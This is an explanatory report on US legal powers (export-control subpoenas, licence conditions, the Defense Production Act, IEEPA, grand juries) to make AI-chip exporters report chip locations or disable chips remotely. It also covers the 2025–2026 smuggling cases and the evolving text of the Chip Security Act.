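# Government Orders to Chip Exporters for Location Data and Remote Disabling

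## What a government could demand from a chip exporter

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the leading ones, and the US government restricts where they can be sent. US companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips, issues the licences. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Here, an exporter is any company that does one of these things with a controlled chip or a server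 containing one.

An export licence determines who may buy a chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is a year later or stop it from running in the wrong hands. Governments may therefore also want location data and remote disabling from exporters. Location data means any record that shows where a chip is, from shipping papers to a reading sent by the running chip. Remote disabling means stopping or degrading a chip from a distance after its sale. Whether a government could compel either depends partly on law and partly on what the exporter still knows and controls after handing over the chip.

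### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 and pays another company to manufacture it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are then sold. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from companies such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo that build the chips into servers, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, rarely deal with end customers. The resellers are many small firms around the world. Finally, a data centre installs the server, and its operator may rent out the computing power to cloud customers.

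A chip that passed through every stage would leave its whereabouts known roughly like this:

| Company | When it owns the chip | What it normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Until its first sale | Whom it sold to and where it shipped; little about resales |
| Server builder | Until it sells the server | The buyer's order, the delivery address, and the buyer's statement of who will use the server |
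| Distributor | Between purchase and resale | Which reseller took the server |
| Reseller | Between purchase and resale | Who the final customer is, or says it is |
| Data-centre or cloud operator | From delivery, unless it leases | Where the server stands and who rents its computing power |
| Cloud customer | Never | What it runs, and often only the region it runs in |

Records are most complete when chips cross the border and sparser afterwards. Before a controlled shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read the filing. There will also be an invoice, a bill of lading or air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and possibly a receiving report from the destination warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's own files show cumulative shipments rather than what a building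 holds today, and that the general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs. One group of foreign data centres, which BIS approved in advance as "validated end users", had to keep such logs and report twice a year. A BIS rule of November 2026 removed that authorisation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Nvidia and the server builders are also not liable for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips, meaning to move them to a place or user that the export authorisation does not allow. Under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a seller may not protect itself by refusing to look. A foreign reseller that breaks the rules is liable under US law, though US authorities may need help from the reseller's government to obtain its records. A seller therefore has good reason to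 check a customer before the sale but less reason to keep tracking the chips afterwards.

### The smuggling cases of 2025 and 2026

This matters because chips do not always stay at the locations listed in their papers. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2026) and Representative Bill Huizenga listed cases of smuggling. One ring bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and stripped off the labels before trying to ship them to China. Four men routed chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 locations and charged three people over papers that listed Malaysia as the destination of chips bound for China. The two legislators had reason to pick striking examples, because they were arguing for their own bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification (a check that a chip is where it is authorised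 to be). Nobody has a reliable total for the smuggling, but the letter quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as worrying that what his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers built by Super Micro, a Californian company, to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use. Many were shipped from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least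 $510 million were allegedly sent to China this way within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. The conspirators allegedly responded by using a "friendly" auditor and false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-centre space for its orders. They also staged thousands of non-working replica servers. Some of these were placed in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025 and used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

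Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. If the allegations are right, a government that had demanded the company's files in mid-2025 would have received orderly records placing the servers in Southeast Asia, and a visiting inspector would have seen boxes with the right labels.

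Checks before a sale can still work. Prosecutors brought a second case that same month, over an alleged smuggling route through Thailand. *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia told CRN the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. This is Nvidia's own account, and the would-be smugglers may have obtained chips elsewhere.

In the Megaspeed case, the seller, Nvidia, could not get a full view. Megaspeed is a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, and Cotton and Huizenga put its imports of Nvidia hardware at over $4.6 billion. A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) gives the chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and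 BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and reported no evidence of diversion, but some of the equipment was still in boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. Such boxes can sit for weeks or months before anyone sets up the computers. Huang's impression was that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", as The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling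 in bruising Senate hearing*. Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to Megaspeed. A senator asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department of that decision, but Huang did not know.

Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China, but attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" and said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, and cited reports that some had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public evidence does not settle who is right, but it shows that the world's largest AI chip company could not say for certain where all the chips were, even with staff on the site and billions of dollars of leverage over the customer. Huang told the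 committee in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia has an interest in making that claim, but the Super Micro indictment supports it.

### Records, measurements and action on the chip

Public debate tends to run together three demands that ask quite different things of a company.

A government could demand records that the exporter already has, as in the May 2025 request to Nvidia. That request covered indirect sales, so the government may read about a reseller's business in a supplier's files before anyone contacts the reseller, as the law firm DTL notes in *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Such a demand takes the exporter little effort to meet, but it yields only what the exporter knew, which may include lies its customers told it.

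A demand for new measurements requires the company to find out something it does not know. The company might send an inspector, require the customer to swear a statement, or query the running chip over a network. Avellar and Grunewald favour timing how long a chip takes to answer servers at known locations. A very quick answer must come from nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip must also prove its identity through attestation, using a secret cryptographic key built into it. Nvidia already has software for tracking chips, called Fleet Intelligence. These remote checks do not work on chips that are switched off in a warehouse, as those in the boxes in Malaysia were.

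A government could demand that the company act on the chip itself, changing how a machine that belongs to someone else behaves. The company might stop the chip from starting, block certain work or make it run slowly. A function built in for this purpose is called a kill switch. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, points out that readings from a chip do not shut it down. Other software may act on those readings, but the maker has to build in that ability deliberately, so a company that can locate every chip it has sold may still be unable to disable any of them.

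### Subpoenas, licences, regulations and wartime orders

Governments can also compel exporters in more than one way. To get existing records, an agency can use an administrative subpoena, a demand for records or testimony that it issues without a judge and can enforce in court. Officials do not always need one. The joint statement on Megaspeed says only that investigators "requested" Nvidia's records, and does not make clear whether Nvidia had a choice. Prosecutors can also issue subpoenas, and the Justice Department has sent some to Nvidia in its smuggling investigations, according to a single unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The source added that Nvidia was cooperating and was not a target.

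BIS can refuse to license an export, so it can require the exporter to accept conditions in return for a licence, such as inspecting the customer's data centre every year. Avellar and Grunewald expect companies to do much of the checking in this way, because BIS is short of money and its technology is outdated. These conditions bind only companies that want a licence, so they don't cover chips exported years ago without one.

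A standing regulation applies to everyone it describes, without individual orders. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a large one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), because Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. The rule requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that sells Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly what 750 H100s provide. It also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for US-owned companies.

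Two parts of the rule are relevant to tracking chips, though neither lets anyone switch a chip off. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can reach chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts selling their computing power to such companies. BIS also expects sellers to obtain and keep records of how the data centre vets its customers, so the rule can create records that the government later subpoenas.

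A wartime directive is an order under a power that war, hostilities or a declared emergency creates or expands. Two American statutes matter most. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president control transactions in foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct industrial output for national defence and demand information from industry. A government that wanted to stop thousands of chips in a hostile country at once would probably use a power of this kind, but the chips would still need a built-in mechanism to carry out the order.

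As of 5 December 2026, no report had come to light of a government publicly ordering AI chips to be remotely disabled. Sharma, writing on 22 November, knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged disabling customers' chips over an export violation. A secret order would not show up in public reports, nor would a company's quiet compliance with one. The lack of reports therefore suggests that remote disabling is not an open practice, but it is poor evidence about whether it would be lawful or possible.

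Without a precedent, the available evidence is indirect. Statutes and regulations show what an official may order and what a company risks by refusing, but their wording is often too general to make clear whether they cover a chip that a foreign customer owns. Past government orders to technology companies show how broadly officials will interpret such wording and whether companies comply, though most of those orders concerned phones, software or telecoms equipment. Engineering tests can establish that a chip is able to report its location or stop working, but they show less about whether an owner with physical possession and a strong motive could defeat the mechanism. The conduct of buyers and sellers shows what they believe governments can order and chips can do, and a customer who suspects a kill switch may stop buying whether or not one exists.

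## US powers to demand chip location data

US officials have several legal powers to make a company in the United States hand over information it already has about its chips. For example, the Commerce Department could have backed its May 2025 request for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed with a subpoena. It is harder to make a company collect information it doesn't have, and only some of the same powers allow it.

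### Export control law

BIS draws its main power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Secretary "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the act. The Secretary can also subpoena any person to testify or to produce "books, records, and other writings". If a company ignores a subpoena, the government has to go to a federal district court. After hearing the company, the court can order it to comply. If the company still refuses, only the court can punish it, for contempt.

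BIS could use a subpoena to make an exporter's sales manager testify under oath about what she knows of a customer, and to obtain a log of every location reading the customer's machines have sent to the exporter. The manager could not refuse on the ground that her answers might incriminate her, but an individual who claims that privilege receives immunity in return, so BIS has reason to be selective about whom it questions. However, the wording of the subpoena power does not require the exporter to take new readings.

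The power to require "any other information" is broader on its face, because information need not be written down. It is also harder to enforce, because the clause that allows court enforcement covers only subpoenas. BIS would have to treat a refusal as a violation of the act, which it could do under *50 U.S.C. § 4819*. That section makes it unlawful to "refrain from engaging in any conduct required by" the act, the regulations, or an order or licence. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

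It is unclear whether "any other information" includes a measurement that nobody has made yet. The U.S. Code (2017) still contained an older provision that let officials "require such reports or the keeping of such records" as they needed, but ECRA's list of enforcement powers has no such phrase. A company could argue that Congress dropped it on purpose. BIS could answer that § 4820 mentions reporting requirements twice, once to protect the information gathered through them and once to keep their cost down, which would be odd if the agency could not impose any. BIS has the stronger argument when it imposes a reporting duty by regulation. Its argument would be much weaker for a letter telling one company to locate several thousand machines, and no published ruling on such a letter has been found.

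Part 762 of the EAR also requires companies subject to US jurisdiction to keep their contracts, invoices, correspondence and other papers on a controlled export for five years. BIS's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* describes how officials obtain these records. They first ask a company in the United States to cooperate voluntarily, then subpoena it, then petition a court. A company abroad that has to keep records under the EAR must also produce them on request, but the rule provides no subpoena or court petition to enforce this.

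Because the rule leaves out inventory logs, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend it to cover them. The rule has a catch-all for other transaction records that a company makes or receives, which might well cover a log that an exporter chose to compile, but no rule requires exporters to compile one.

BIS could change this fairly quickly. ECRA exempts nearly all of the agency's work under the act from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments, and from the usual process for challenging a rule in court. The president would have to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress beforehand. The Paperwork Reduction Act would also require BIS to get the White House budget office's approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions. The Chip Security Act would require a record of chip locations, but BIS could probably create much of that record without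 the act.

### Reporting as the price of a licence

Licence conditions are BIS's surest way to make a company create data. An exporter that accepts a licence and then fails to file a report the licence requires breaks the law under § 4819, and BIS needs no subpoena to establish the duty to report.

The weakness is the timing, because most sales to Malaysia needed no licence until the November 2026 rule. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence after granting it, but that does little about chips the customer already has. BIS can, however, delay the next licence until the exporter accounts for the earlier chips. An exporter with a large order waiting has a strong motive to send someone to count them, even if no statute requires it.

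### What a court would ask

If a company challenges a subpoena as excessive, the legal test favours the agency. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted a Labor Department demand for wage records. The Supreme Court held that the department didn't need probable cause to believe the publishers had broken the law. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation and that the requested documents were relevant and adequately described.

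Four years later, the Court stated the test in its usual form in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or because it wants assurance that there is none. Courts later added that compliance must not be unreasonably burdensome.

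Suppose BIS subpoenaed an exporter for the location of every chip sold to one named customer since January 2024. A court would almost certainly uphold the subpoena. Diversion violates ECRA, so BIS has authority to investigate it. The demand is definite because it covers a single customer, a known set of products and a stated period. The location is relevant because BIS is trying to learn whether the chips have moved. The exporter could object that tracing each chip through paper files is too much work, but judges seldom excuse a large company for that reason, and a server builder will probably have the serial numbers in a database. BIS would have more trouble defending a demand for the location of every chip the company had ever sold, particularly if BIS named no investigation.

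Winning in court would still not give BIS a location for each chip. The judge would be enforcing a subpoena for records, and the exporter would comply by handing over the records it has, even if they lack locations for some chips. If the locations are in a database, the exporter might argue that a list of each chip's last reported location is a new document because nobody had printed one before. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected a similar argument in a 2021 freedom-of-information case, holding that an agency does not create a new record when it searches a database and extracts part of it. A judge would probably take the same view of a subpoena, although that case concerned a different statute. The same reasoning would not cover sending a new signal to a server in Malaysia, because the company has no record of the result until the server replies.

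The Constitution does not seem to bar the government from making a company create new records. In *Morton Salt*, the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to write new reports, rather than hand over existing files, showing how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing. The Court upheld the demand because Congress had expressly given the commission power to require special reports. Whether officials can make an exporter compile new location data therefore depends mostly on the wording of the statute they use.

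### The Defense Production Act

Unlike ECRA's enforcement section, section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4555) expressly lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may also require reports, require companies to keep records, and inspect their premises. BIS already uses this power, by delegation, for mandatory surveys of American industry. BIS did not have to use it in 2021, when the Commerce Department asked chip companies for supply data and relied on voluntary answers.

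The closest precedent for demanding location data is an executive order of October 2023, in which President Biden invoked the DPA to require owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule requiring regular reports, so no court decided whether the DPA authorized such a requirement.

Section 705 has limits that an exporter could invoke. The information must serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA, which concerns the capacity of American industry to support national defence. A survey of where American-made chips end up could fit that purpose. An investigation of a single smuggler fits less well and seems better suited to ECRA. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry beforehand and confirm that no federal agency can provide adequate data. An exporter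 might point out that BIS already holds its export filings, but BIS could reply that the filings show what companies shipped, not where the chips are now.

The power also has a geographic limit. Under another section of the U.S. Code, the DPA applies to the United States, its territories and possessions, and the District of Columbia. That shouldn't stop the president from requiring a Californian company to report on chips in Malaysia, because the company that must report is in the United States. But the president probably could not use section 705 to require anything of the data centre in Malaysia.

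When officials demand a "report" under section 705, they can clearly require an exporter to write down what it knows about each chip and to keep better records from now on. Requiring the exporter to ask its customers for information seems a modest extension. Requiring it to install measuring software on someone else's server would be a much larger one, and the text of section 705 offers little support for it. The criminal penalty for wilful refusal is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A large exporter could easily absorb the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

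As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress has recently been renewing it for short periods. The act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog. A defence law of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set the current date. It was part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

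Congress has not passed a longer renewal of the Defense Production Act. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to September 2031, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that the White House has sent Congress its requests for another stopgap. Another short extension looks likely, but one also looked likely before the act lapsed last year.

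If the DPA lapsed, it's unclear whether the information power would survive. Section 705 extends the power beyond the lapse "for a period of two years thereafter", but the U.S. Code's *§ 4564. Termination of chapter* omits section 705 from its list of sections that survive expiry. The government would argue that the specific two-year clause prevails over the general list. An exporter would reply that the information must help carry out the DPA, and that little of the act would be left to carry out. An exporter that had refused a demand before the lapse would be in a worse position, because the DPA preserves the government's right to sue over earlier violations.

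A similar power outside the DPA might fill part of the gap. Section 4818 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, "Data collection authority of President", has nearly the same wording as the DPA provision, but officials can use it only to carry out certain Title 10 chapters on the defence industry.

### Emergency powers under IEEPA

IEEPA goes further than the DPA, but the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials may then require any person subject to US jurisdiction to keep full records of regulated transactions and report on them under oath. They may also demand reports on any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A server owned by a Malaysian company is such property, so an exporter could not object that its involvement ended with the sale. The Treasury usually enforces IEEPA orders, and the criminal penalties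 match those under ECRA.

The government can demand this information without a war. After the previous export control statute expired in 2001, the government ran the EAR, including its record-keeping duties, under IEEPA for most of the time until ECRA replaced that statute in 2018. An exporter ordered under IEEPA to report on its chips would therefore find it hard to argue that IEEPA doesn't cover the demand at all. It could more plausibly dispute how much it must do to find the information. Officials can insist on complete information, but they can't make a company swear to facts that only its customer knows.

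### Grand juries and Congress

The Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed gives prosecutors another way to demand location data. They can subpoena documents, objects and testimony in the name of a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge should reject a relevance objection unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material will help the investigation. A company that still refuses faces contempt. A grand jury subpoena is about the strongest possible order for existing records, but it does not require the company to create new ones.

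Secrecy rules generally bar prosecutors from giving grand jury material to BIS for use in licensing decisions without a court's permission. By contrast, officials at BIS and other federal agencies who obtain information relevant to enforcing ECRA must share it with the other agencies that enforce the act, subject to protections for intelligence and police sources. A government that wanted a lasting record of chip locations would therefore do better to collect it through BIS than through a grand jury.

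Congressional committees can subpoena companies on any subject on which Congress could legislate, including chip exports. Enforcement is slow because the full chamber must vote to hold a witness in contempt, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, although the Senate can also ask a court for a civil order. Committees can't compel companies to create data, so they often send written questions and rely on companies wanting to look helpful.

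Committee leaders have an easier way to see the government's own files. Under § 4820, BIS must give export control information to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks, so the minority does not need to win a vote. Members may not disclose what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that keeping it secret is against the national interest.

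Defense Daily also reports that President Trump recently directed federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks them for information about their work. The directive could slow a chip company's answers to Congress if the company holds government contracts.

### Communications and surveillance laws

Some exporters receive data from machines they sold years ago, which raises the question of whether the laws on phone and internet companies apply to them. Those laws were written for carriers, email services and cloud companies, and mostly fit chip designers poorly.

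The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers services through which users send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public over a network. A designer that receives status readings from a customer's server is one end of the exchange, like a shop that receives an order by email. The act therefore gives the readings no special protection, and the government can obtain them with an ordinary subpoena. The act may also not apply because its definition of an electronic communication excludes signals from a tracking device. A chip that reports its location might count as a tracking device, which is defined as a device that permits someone to track the movement of a person or object.

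However, an exporter that runs an online service where customers store information about their own machines may be a provider under the act for that information. Officials would then need a court order based on specific facts for most records and a warrant for the contents of stored files, which may make some location data harder to get.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires those providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. Ordinary subpoena law has much the same effect on companies that are not providers. A Californian exporter can't avoid a demand for its logs by keeping them on a server in Singapore, though foreign law may forbid it to comply.

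FISA section 702 is the surveillance law most likely to apply to a chip company. It lets the government direct communications providers to help collect foreign intelligence from targets who are not Americans and are outside the United States. Congress expanded the definition of a provider in 2024 to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A chip designer that can log in to customers' servers for maintenance might meet that definition, but one that only receives readings probably does not. Section 702 is also meant for collecting the communications of particular targets, which can include companies. It could help the government see what a suspected smuggler is writing to a broker, but it is poorly suited to accounting for 8,000 chips. The 2024 amendment extended section 702 for only two years, so a new directive depends on a later renewal.

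National security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval, are narrower. The main kind applies only to communications companies and covers only subscriber details and records of who contacted whom. Other kinds apply to banks and credit agencies. None covers a chip designer's records of its customers' hardware, although the FBI might learn who paid for smuggled hardware by sending a letter to the smuggler's bank.

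### Whether Carpenter protects the location of a server

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the police should have gotten a warrant before obtaining 127 days of records from a suspect's phone companies. The records placed his phone near several robberies. The Court reasoned that people carry phones almost everywhere, so the records gave a detailed picture of his private life, which he had not really chosen to share.

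Very little of that applies to a server, whose location shows where a company keeps its equipment rather than where anyone sleeps or worships. Chief Justice Roberts described the decision as narrow and expected the government to keep using subpoenas in the great majority of investigations. The Court had already held in *Morton Salt* that businesses have weaker privacy claims than individuals. A foreign company would struggle to raise this argument at all, because the Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not protect a foreigner's property abroad.

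An American owner might have a better case if officials ordered an exporter to add a tracker to machines it had already sold. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car to track its movements. Because that ruling rested on interference with someone's property, it doesn't help a company that wants to withhold readings it already has.

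### An example with 8,000 chips

In 2025, a hypothetical exporter in California sold 8,000 chips, in 1,000 servers of eight chips each, for use by a data-centre operator in Malaysia. It needed no licence. It shipped 5,000 of the chips to the operator and sold the other 3,000 to a distributor in Singapore, which gave it a statement naming the operator as the final user. The operator has switched on a monitoring service for 2,000 of the chips it received directly, and those chips send the exporter a reading every day. BIS suspects that chips have been diverted.

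| Power | What it would yield | Can it require new data? |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA subpoena | Sales and shipping papers for all 8,000 chips, and the logs for 2,000 | No |
| EAR production request | The same papers, but perhaps not the logs | No |
| Licence condition | Nothing now; a count of the chips if the exporter wants to ship more | Yes, for licensed exports |
| DPA section 705 | A report on each chip's last known location, and better records from then on | Yes, within limits |
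| IEEPA reporting order | A similar report, under oath | Yes, after a declared emergency |
| Grand jury subpoena | The same papers and logs, with testimony from staff | No |
| Congressional subpoena | The same papers and logs, more slowly | No |

Suppose the operator has secretly sent 1,500 of the 3,000 indirectly sold chips to China. The subpoenas would produce a Singapore delivery address and a signed statement that the chips were bound for Malaysia. The daily readings would show no problem, because they come from other machines. A DPA or IEEPA order would at least make the exporter admit in writing that it had no direct knowledge of 6,000 chips. If the exporter then asked the operator about them, the operator could lie, and the exporter could pass on the lie in good faith.

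The operator is partly subject to US law. If it transferred the chips to China, the EAR governed that transfer, and the operator must produce the records that the EAR require it to keep. If it ignored the request, BIS would have no easy way to bring it before an American court but could cut it off from further American goods.

BIS can also inspect chips in person. Section 4820 authorises it to verify shipments after delivery, but its investigations abroad must be consistent with applicable law, so in practice it needs the Malaysian government's consent. Under an October 2022 policy, if a host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can add the company concerned to the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the more severe Entity List. The threat of being listed gives an operator that hopes to buy the next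 generation of chips a reason to admit inspectors, though neither listing would locate the missing 1,500 chips.

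## What the Chip Security Act would require

BIS can obtain an exporter's existing records fairly easily, but it has trouble making the exporter find out where its chips are now. The Chip Security Act would solve much of this problem. It would order the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to require some check against diversion for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and would let the department keep a record of where each chip is.

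The act is not yet law. As of 5 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but had not released the final text. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the private talks, reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang. He had not previously signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

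Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the vote can be close. In July the House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If the package failed, the act would lapse when the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027. President Trump's support is also uncertain, since in November his administration was discussing the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

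### How the text changed

Eastland's sources said the negotiators had made only minimal changes. The newest public full text appears to be *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, which Huizenga, the act's House sponsor, drafted for the defence bill. The final wording may differ.

The act began as a shorter and stricter bill. Huizenga, Foster and colleagues (2025), four Republicans and four Democrats, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025. The original text gave Commerce 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted" with a way to verify its location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute dated 15 July, allowed a year and accepted inspections instead of anything on the chip.

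The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
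|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether it has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same as in March |
| Do inspections count? | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must make them | Licence holders must make them | Commerce's rule must require them | Commerce's rule may require them |
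| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Licence holders | Companies without a licence too | Companies without a licence too |

Between March and June, the bill's reporting requirement went from mandatory to optional. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's wording, under which the final rule "includes a reporting requirement". In June, Huizenga changed this to "may include" and dropped a phrase that required secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, Commerce need only go as far as its own report to Congress recommends, so a cautious department could require little of itself.

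### Which chips and which checks

The June amendment covers chips and computers in a few export control categories, and anything equivalent or substantially similar. It excludes products not meant for data centres, ordinary central processors, and chips that mainly route network traffic. The May 2025 bill had no such exclusions and could have covered the most powerful gaming cards.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed in Malaysia would not need a new check until it moved or changed hands.

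An exporter might satisfy Commerce with periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site. Commerce could also accept a periodic certification from an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for. The company would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could do this, but a company that sells servers outright probably could not. Under the June text, Commerce could also accept certifications from other firms it considers reliable. However, the text's conditions on control mention only American companies, so it's unclear what a foreign firm would have to prove.

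Commerce could instead require network pings, in which a trusted server times the chip's replies, or any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted to a destination of concern. These destinations are China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus any that Commerce adds.

Senator Warren, who supports the act, told reporters its aim was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The June text is less strict. It lets Commerce vary the requirements by region and company, and a data centre that passes its inspections might never need a tag.

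### The duty to report

Under both 2025 versions, a company with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. It would not have had to report without such information.

Under the 2026 texts, the company would have to notify BIS if, after a reasonable time to repair or repeat the check, it could not confirm that a chip had *not* been illegally diverted. Suppose that in 2028, with pings required, the exporter had sold the 1,500 chips that the hypothetical Malaysian operator secretly sent to China, and that the operator unplugged them. The exporter could argue under the 2025 wording that the missing pings were not credible information, but it would have to report them under the March 2026 wording. A seller whose chips were still in boxes,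 as some of Megaspeed's were, would also have to report.

The newer wording is narrower in another respect. The 2025 versions would have required a report if a server were moved from its licensed location in Malaysia to Thailand, but the newer wording might not, because the server hasn't necessarily gone to a destination of concern. The June text also leaves Commerce to decide, after public comment, who would have to report, and chip designers, server builders and data centres might each prefer that the duty fall on one of the others.

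### A record of every exported chip

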